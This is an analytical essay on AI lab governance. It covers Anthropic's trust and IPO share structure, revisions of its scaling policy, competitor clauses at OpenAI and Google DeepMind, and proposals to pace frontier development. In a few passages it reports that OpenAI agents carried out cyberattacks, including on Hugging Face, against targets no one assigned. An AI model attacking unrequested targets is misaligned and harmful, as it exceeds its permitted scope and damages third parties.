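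Insiders also control enforcement of the trust agreement. According to the lawyers quoted in the essay, the right to enforce it belongs to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected the mission, the public they are meant to benefit would have no clear way to make them act.

### The founders' share and the public offering

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document American companies must file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

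| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

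Class F is a single share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the general vote, which covers most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1%, and that they would keep it even if they gave away almost all their other shares. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

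These rules mainly protect the mission from outside investors. Under Delaware's default rules, removing the benefit purpose from the certificate requires board approval and a majority of stockholders' votes. Outside investors would therefore need the founders' votes and the support of at least some directors chosen by the trust.

The mission is less protected from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the people who could release Anthropic from its commitment are largely the people who run it. He adds that the trust would take control once enough founders had left, so on his reading it is partly a successor to the founders and only partly a check on them.

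The renegotiation models raise the question of whether founders and employees would gain from dropping the mission. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. That would be a strong incentive for most people, although extra billions may matter little to someone who already has several.

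Employees' votes are harder to predict. Many joined because of the mission and might vote to protect it, but many also own stock. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, they could face a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI, except that these employees would have formal votes on some matters and could also threaten to leave.

The founders' control came from a renegotiation. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked its existing shareholders to approve the new structure. The shareholders gave up influence that they might later have used against the mission. But the change also shows that Anthropic can rewrite its governance when the people with power agree, and next time they might agree to weaken the mission.

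### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its mission might cost them money. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a September Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes a draft of the filing in which Anthropic cautioned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term and "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". In the filed version, Lichtenberg found a further warning that holders of Class A shares will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

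Companies include such warnings largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a rival shouldn't treat them as proof of sincerity. They have some value as a commitment, because an investor who bought shares after reading them would find it hard to complain if Anthropic later delayed a profitable product. But they only make restraint safer for the directors and don't penalise a lack of it. Mowshowitz thought the filing as a whole downplayed Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

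Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Two days earlier, the company had expected a price between $70 and $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company sold the shares at $83 and that they opened at $111.50. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the offering, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

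The warnings evidently didn't deter investors. They may have thought the mission would cost little, or expected growth to outweigh the cost. A competitor could reasonably take the price they paid as weak evidence that the mission doesn't bind Anthropic very tightly.

Anthropic has also made financial commitments that work against restraint. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. These contracts probably commit Anthropic to growth, much as building a large plant would. The suppliers have both the right and the motive to enforce them, while no one outside Anthropic has a comparable claim to hold it to restraint.

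### xAI and Google DeepMind

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. It did not announce the change, which the press reported only in August 2025. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026.

A rival that had relied on xAI's benefit purpose would have been wrong for more than a year without knowing it. Most rivals would not have been so trusting, but the case shows how easily a company can drop a legal purpose when one person dominates it and no outsider has a veto. It also suggests that competitors should check a lab's current state filings rather than rely on its past descriptions of itself.

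Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware corporation, and has no separate legal duty to the public. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent structure after Google bought the company in 2014, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News notes that the words weren't legally binding.

In everyday decisions, the difference between Alphabet and a PBC may be fairly small. Courts give the directors of ordinary companies wide discretion too, and Alphabet's board could justify large spending on safety as good for the company in the long run. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't force them to put profit first, and they could choose to be as cautious as Anthropic's founders. But Alphabet has no equivalent of the LTBT to choose directors who might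 insist on caution, and its board would have no stated purpose to cite if it openly sacrificed long-run profit.

### Whether guardians do too little or too much

Legal scholars broadly agree that PBC status is a weak constraint by itself. They disagree more about whether a company can fix this by giving power over its decisions to people outside its ordinary investor base, as OpenAI and Anthropic have.

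The usual objection is that such guardians will give in to commercial pressure. "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance", an essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes employees with stock as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the social mission, and concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir argue that directors appointed to represent the public have largely symbolic influence because they lack shareholder backing or financial leverage. The failed dismissal of Altman supports both arguments.

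Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little but think they may also do too much. No one can set incentives for a guardian whose goal is as open-ended as benefiting humanity, and investors can't replace guardians who go wrong. They could therefore harm investors and set back their own cause at once. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the only other company they know of with a similar structure. (Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.)

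When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. The directors appointed their own successors, and for about two decades they and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors, who wanted the company's Israeli licensee to stop selling the ice cream, announced that they would not renew its licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, before the licence had expired, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream indefinitely.

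The case may be weaker evidence about overzealous guardians than Fried and Reiter suggest. The directors failed because Unilever controlled the operations and finances and could bypass them. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff posed a similar threat to OpenAI's board. In both cases the guardians had the right to make a decision but not enough control over the business to enforce it. A structure that gave guardians more control over a lab's models, computing contracts and money might work better, but it would also make a mistaken guardian more dangerous.

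Fried and Reiter see the failsafe in Anthropic's trust, which they call a "kill switch", as a sensible response to this danger, though they acknowledge that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little. When they wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of investors could still use it. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, so public investors probably can't use it without them. The switch may therefore protect investors less than Fried and Reiter thought, without making the trustees any more able to stand up to the founders.

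Three companies are too few for either side to show how guardians usually behave. The LTBT has not yet faced a public conflict in which its directors had to choose between the mission and a large profit, so its record is little evidence of what they would do.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two labs would do much good, because unguarded firms would quickly take any profitable opportunities the guarded ones gave up. That assumes labs' choices are strategic substitutes, which is far from certain.

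## The safety promises AI labs have published and revised

Several labs have published policies that name particular dangers and the precautions the lab will take against each. These policies are closer to action commitments than a charter is, but a lab can usually rewrite its own policy without asking its shareholders or a regulator.

### The original pause rule

Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 to manage catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels of biology laboratories, with stricter security and safeguards at each higher level. If its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

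The pause rule applied whatever other labs did, except in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception, under which it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections, since Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. A competitor who read that version closely would have known that Anthropic might not keep the pause rule if a rival went ahead without equivalent protections.

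The policy affected Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the main danger came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, not from theft by a few employees. In March 2025 Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

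Each change may have been reasonable, and other revisions added obligations. But competitors could see that Anthropic was willing to adjust a standard shortly before having to meet it.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended the general pause rule. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

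The difference is clearest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that no one, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic could carry out all of its plans and still be unable to make that argument.

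The rewrite also introduced public Risk Reports and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it has gone ahead with them. The roadmap sets goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not regard as "hard commitments".

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it gave up the rule.

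Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing partly supports this reasoning, because in the model a lab that is level with or behind its rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone. But the reasoning also assumes that a pause wouldn't persuade other labs to pause, which a public commitment might have helped to do.

Another argument for the change is that people can be more candid about risks when their findings don't trigger an automatic pause. If a finding of danger can halt a company's main business, the people assessing the model have a strong incentive to decide that it is still safe. Anthropic now commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models would pose much the same risks anyway. The drawback is that an honest warning does less good if the company doesn't have to act on it.

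### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 retained some promises to delay in an appendix on competitors. These promises depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning it has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Case | Trigger | Promise | Does delay follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
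| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it matches them |
| General improvement | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

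Anthropic decides whether a trigger has occurred and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each Risk Report and the resulting plans. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that competitors would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

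The first promise limits how much Anthropic can lose. Suppose it is eight months ahead and considers a three-month lead insignificant. If its rivals keep advancing at their usual rate, it can delay for five months and then resume, still three months ahead. A rival might believe this promise because Anthropic would give up only part of its lead.

The second promise is hard to trigger. If there are four relevant competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four can is about 41%. If Anthropic would obtain strong evidence about each safe competitor only half the time, the chance that it has such evidence for all four is below 3%.

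Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which may well be the usual situation. Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### Later versions and a moving threshold

The wording of the three cases did not change between February and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

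The meaning of "highly capable" changed more. In February, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, the threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. If capabilities would normally grow ninefold in a year on Anthropic's measure, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth.

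The second route also requires that the pace be double the fastest Anthropic has sustained without such help, that automation plausibly account for much of the increase, and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic clarified in July that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been hard to define.

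A small difference in measurement can therefore decide whether the delay promises could apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of two, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

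On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The announcement gives some support to the argument that the new policy makes candour easier. But it also shows that a declaration now requires little of Anthropic. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige the company to delay anything, because both promises to delay also depend on its competitors.

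### Whether the old rule was ever a commitment

Critics of the February rewrite objected that people had relied on a promise. In 2023 Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had defended responsible scaling policies in an essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. Someone persuaded by the essay might have taken a job at Anthropic or put less effort into campaigning for a legal pause. The broader complaint appears in the title of techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

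Anthropic can fairly reply that it always described the policy as a living document and published its revisions. Readers also knew about the 2024 exception for careless rivals. These points weaken both the charge of deception and the claim that the policy bound the company.

An unconditional pause rule and a conditional one require much the same thing when rivals are also careful. They differ when rivals press ahead, and Anthropic abandoned the unconditional rule because it expected rivals to do so. The old rule therefore probably never worked as a commitment to influence competitors when it would have mattered most. The board could change it, and no outsider who stood to lose from a change could veto it.

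The rule may still have been a commitment in a more limited sense, since a rule can change how a company prepares even if the company would not obey it in the worst case. The prospect of a pause gave Anthropic's managers a reason to have safeguards ready before a model needed them. Anthropic calls this pressure a "forcing function" and counts it among the old policy's successes.

The new version can be both more credible and easier to satisfy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose Anthropic's safeguards have fallen behind, and there is a 20% chance that one of the two promises to delay applies and an 80% chance that Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival. Suppose also that it would keep a promise to delay 95% of the time in the first situation and 10% in the second.

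Under the old rule, Anthropic would keep its promise to delay 27% of the time. Under the new rule it would keep its promise 95% of the time, but the promise would cover only a fifth of cases, so it would delay 19% of the time overall. Rivals should therefore trust the new promise more but expect Anthropic to delay less often. The difference in how often it delays would disappear if Anthropic were as likely to delay in the uncovered cases without a promise as it was under the old rule.

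A conditional promise can also reward rivals for being careful, but only if they know what would earn the reward. Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as a strong safety argument or a significant lead. A competitor that improved its safeguards in the hope that Anthropic would do the same couldn't be sure it had met the condition, or easily prove that Anthropic had broken its promise. The promise would have more influence if an outside judge decided when each condition was met.

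### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development at the higher "Critical" level. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

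The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause. It describes some precautions as recommendations for the industry, because they would do society little good unless all relevant developers took them. Google's adoption of the framework may therefore depend on whether other organisations adopt similar protocols. The clause sets no standard of proof and no minimum level of protection.

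OpenAI needs strong evidence that a rival is careless before it can relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Labs usually know little about one another's internal precautions, and without such evidence OpenAI must keep its safeguards while Anthropic may proceed. As written, OpenAI's clause is the stronger commitment, although OpenAI interprets its own policy and can rewrite it.

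Suppose that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all keep their safeguards at 8 on a ten-point scale, and a fourth developer releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 3. That release would free all three from their commitments, even though none of them had wanted to be the first to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI could drop to 4 if it judged that the extra risk was small, Google could decide not to follow its own protocols, and Anthropic would no longer have to match its more careful competitors, because not every competitor was careful.

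The reverse is also a problem, because if all three labs started at 3, each could cite the others as its reason for staying there. OpenAI's rule that it must stay above the careless developer at least prevents labs with that rule from undercutting one another down to zero.

One solution is for all the labs to respond to the same event instead of to one another's policies. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities should pause certain work, and that other developers, once notified, should pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be enforced through public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or the law. Because competitors would also pause, a developer's pause would not give them the lead, though the developer would still have some reason to avoid finding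 a dangerous capability.

### Amodei's plan to slow the industry

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company wanted developers to coordinate and be able to verify one another's compliance. techtrenches.dev stresses that Anthropic would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did so too.

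In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets no one had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

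He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination could be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

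The company's October filing for its public offering appears to have kept to that position. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would not slow frontier AI development on its own. He adds that the filing presents AI that improves AI as central to the company's business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An investor could hardly read that as a promise of unilateral restraint.

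A month later Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve its security and the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

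| Measure | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | No; Anthropic committed to this in September |
| Delay of the next model's pretraining from November to January | No; Anthropic may extend it |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | No, but Anthropic calls it an experiment |
| Longer legal wait before such use, and other limits on pace | Yes; Congress would have to act |
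| International slowdown | Yes; governments would have to agree |

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. A delay that has already happened is better evidence of caution than a promise, although outsiders can't be sure caution was the only reason for it. Investors didn't seem to think it would cost much. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although other news may have contributed.

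The 14-day wait is a more precise promise. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a lab trained such a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research about 16% of the time, while a 90-day wait would keep it out until its successor was ready. Progress would slow by less than either figure suggests, because researchers could keep using older models.

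Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the two-week wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends a "Race to the Top", in which a successful lab makes good practices attractive to its rivals. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This could influence a rival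 that cares only about hiring, whether or not it trusts Anthropic's mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but worries that candidates may cite a practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important it is. His larger objection is that a lab that tries to lead on safety by being ahead also encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that the strategy also works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a lab that is behind. His argument therefore depends on the extra influence being worth the extra speed.

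### What embedded evaluators can verify

Embedded evaluators could make several of these promises easier to check. Amodei wants them to verify that companies follow their safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. With enough access, evaluators could confirm that pretraining had not begun before January or that researchers had not used a new model during its first 14 days.

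METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows some of what an outside group can learn. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

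Rivals learned much less than METR did. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this evidence because it could speed up other developers. A competitor deciding whether to slow down in return would therefore have to trust METR's judgment without seeing the removed evidence.

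Evaluators can't verify what Anthropic's leaders will do when a delay becomes more expensive, and Amodei's proposal gives them a duty to report but no power to stop a training run. Evaluators with access only to Anthropic can't establish whether OpenAI or Google has met the conditions in Anthropic's policy. If one evaluation organisation had access to every leading lab, it could tell each of them whether the others were keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how their models worked, but Anthropic's competitors would have to agree to let it in.

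## How competitors have responded to safety-focused labs

A safety-focused lab has influenced a competitor only if the competitor did something it would not otherwise have done. The order of events is rarely enough to establish this, because the leading labs hire from the same pool of researchers, answer to the same governments and, in the summer of 2026, had similar accidents within weeks of one another. The best evidence would be a rival that saw what the safety-focused lab did and then accepted a disadvantage that no law, accident or customer had forced on it, but few episodes come close to this.

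### New labs in answer to old ones

OpenAI's founders feared that Google would build advanced AI first. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. OpenAI launched that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

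Google almost certainly noticed the founding of OpenAI, which hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best-known researchers, but there is little sign that it slowed down in response. It was already keeping LaMDA, a conversational model it had announced in 2021, from the general public, partly because a chatbot's mistakes could damage its reputation. That caution ended after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's management declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch.

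OpenAI's product alarmed Google because it threatened Google's search business, and a startup with the same product and no mission would have alarmed Google just as much. OpenAI's stated mission had its effect earlier, when it helped the new lab attract donors and researchers who might not have funded or joined an ordinary company. The mission probably changed the race by adding a competitor.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a lab that put more weight on safety. OpenAI had lost several senior people, and the new company's stated purpose was public, but OpenAI still launched ChatGPT within two years. One possible reason is that some of the people most inclined to argue for delay had left, though no outsider can tell how much difference they would have made. Musk and Sutskever also started new labs after leaving OpenAI. Musk founded xAI, and in 2024 Sutskever co-founded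 Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a new entrant raises the risk of disaster unless it also reduces enmity between the teams. If two teams each choose a safety level of one half, adding a third team lowers everyone's level to one third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. To cancel that increase, the newcomer would have to reduce every team's enmity by a third. This may overstate the harm from the real entrants, because their founders would otherwise have stayed at the older labs and helped them move faster.

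### The Claude model of 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In March 2023, it said that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it was releasing Claude because the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed.

Competitors could not respond to Anthropic's restraint when it happened, because Anthropic hadn't announced it. But *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, Anthropic gave up the benefits of an early launch while OpenAI acted as though Anthropic were about to launch. OpenAI was also holding back GPT-4 that winter. It had finished training the model in August 2022 and tested it for months before releasing it on 14 March 2023, the day Anthropic released Claude.

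It's hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. An early release might have won it the fame that went to ChatGPT, but a small company might also have struggled to find enough computing power for millions of users. The episode is poor evidence about how rivals respond to restraint, because Anthropic didn't announce its decision in 2022. If it had, OpenAI might have felt less hurried, or it might have seen a chance to get ahead.

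### Who copied the safety frameworks

Imitation is easier to trace. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, most of its large American competitors published something similar.

| Lab | First published framework | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Britain was preparing an AI safety summit for November |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Britain had asked leading labs for their safety policies that autumn |
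| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | A second summit opened in Seoul four days later |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft) | February 2025 | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul fell that month |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the best candidate for a case of imitation. It appeared three months after Anthropic's policy and had the same basic design, in which more dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards. But the two labs also had a common source, the group now called METR, which had been developing the general idea and discussing it with AI companies.

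The group of frameworks published in February 2025 is better explained by the deadline set at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies had promised there to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments just before the Paris summit and promised an update to its framework, which it published in April.

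Legal requirements then began to replace voluntary promises. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for a similar document. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". The risks it covers include the four that the European code singles out: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The inclusion of manipulation suggests that OpenAI was responding to the code, since a company copying Anthropic's policy would have had little reason to add it.

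Anthropic may still have had some influence through the laws themselves. It endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and legislators could more easily demand a document that several companies had already shown they could write. OpenAI now supports such laws as well, and its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* welcomes the frontier-safety legislation of California, New York and Illinois as a step towards a common baseline.

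However, publishing a framework is easy, and a rival could copy the document without changing anything it releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may not change what the company releases either, because leadership can reject the safeguards its Safety Advisory Group recommends, with a board committee overseeing the decision.

The framework did affect development in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company expanded testing, paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed work on Astra, as its framework required.

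Anthropic had dropped its general pause rule more than five months earlier. If OpenAI had kept its framework mainly to match Anthropic's, that would have been a convenient time to relax it. So by 2026 OpenAI's framework seems not to have depended on Anthropic's example, even if that example had encouraged OpenAI to write it. The slowdown was also short, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

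### The Pentagon takes its business elsewhere

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that can keep a company's products out of defence work. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

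This refusal was public, and Anthropic held to it under pressure. A rival took the work anyway, as expected when choices are strategic substitutes. The department needed only one willing supplier, so even if each of the other three companies had had an independent 70% chance of refusing, it would still have had a 66% chance of finding one.

Whether OpenAI adopted the limits is less clear. Altman said that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics replied that the agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of American citizens. If the two companies' terms had been equivalent, the department would have had little reason to punish one and sign with the other, unless the quarrel was about something else, such as who would have the final say over a disputed use.

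OpenAI might have made the deal even if Anthropic had not refused. Companies seldom negotiate a classified contract in a few hours, so the talks had presumably begun earlier. The refusal may have affected the timing or wording of the contract more than OpenAI's decision to supply the military.

The direct cost to Anthropic was modest. The contract's full $200 million would have been less than 2% of its revenue in the next quarter, which exceeded $11.5 billion. The supply-chain label could have cost much more by driving away defence contractors. But Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store chart in the days after the dispute. If customers reward a refusal, rivals have a commercial reason to adopt similar limits, or at least to announce them.

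### OpenAI slowed first

Amodei's main competitors quickly agreed with his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development. But OpenAI had begun to slow parts of its work weeks before the essay appeared.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI discloses that it is slowing work on Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| 11 September | The press reports that Altman has discussed a joint voluntary pause with staff |
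| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay; Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse it |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic postpones its next round of pretraining by at least six weeks |

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The two main reasons it gave were the evidence about Astra and its own agents' cyberattacks on the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei later cited the same attacks in his essay, so the accident at OpenAI appears to have changed Anthropic's position. Anthropic's delay came three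 months after OpenAI's first one.

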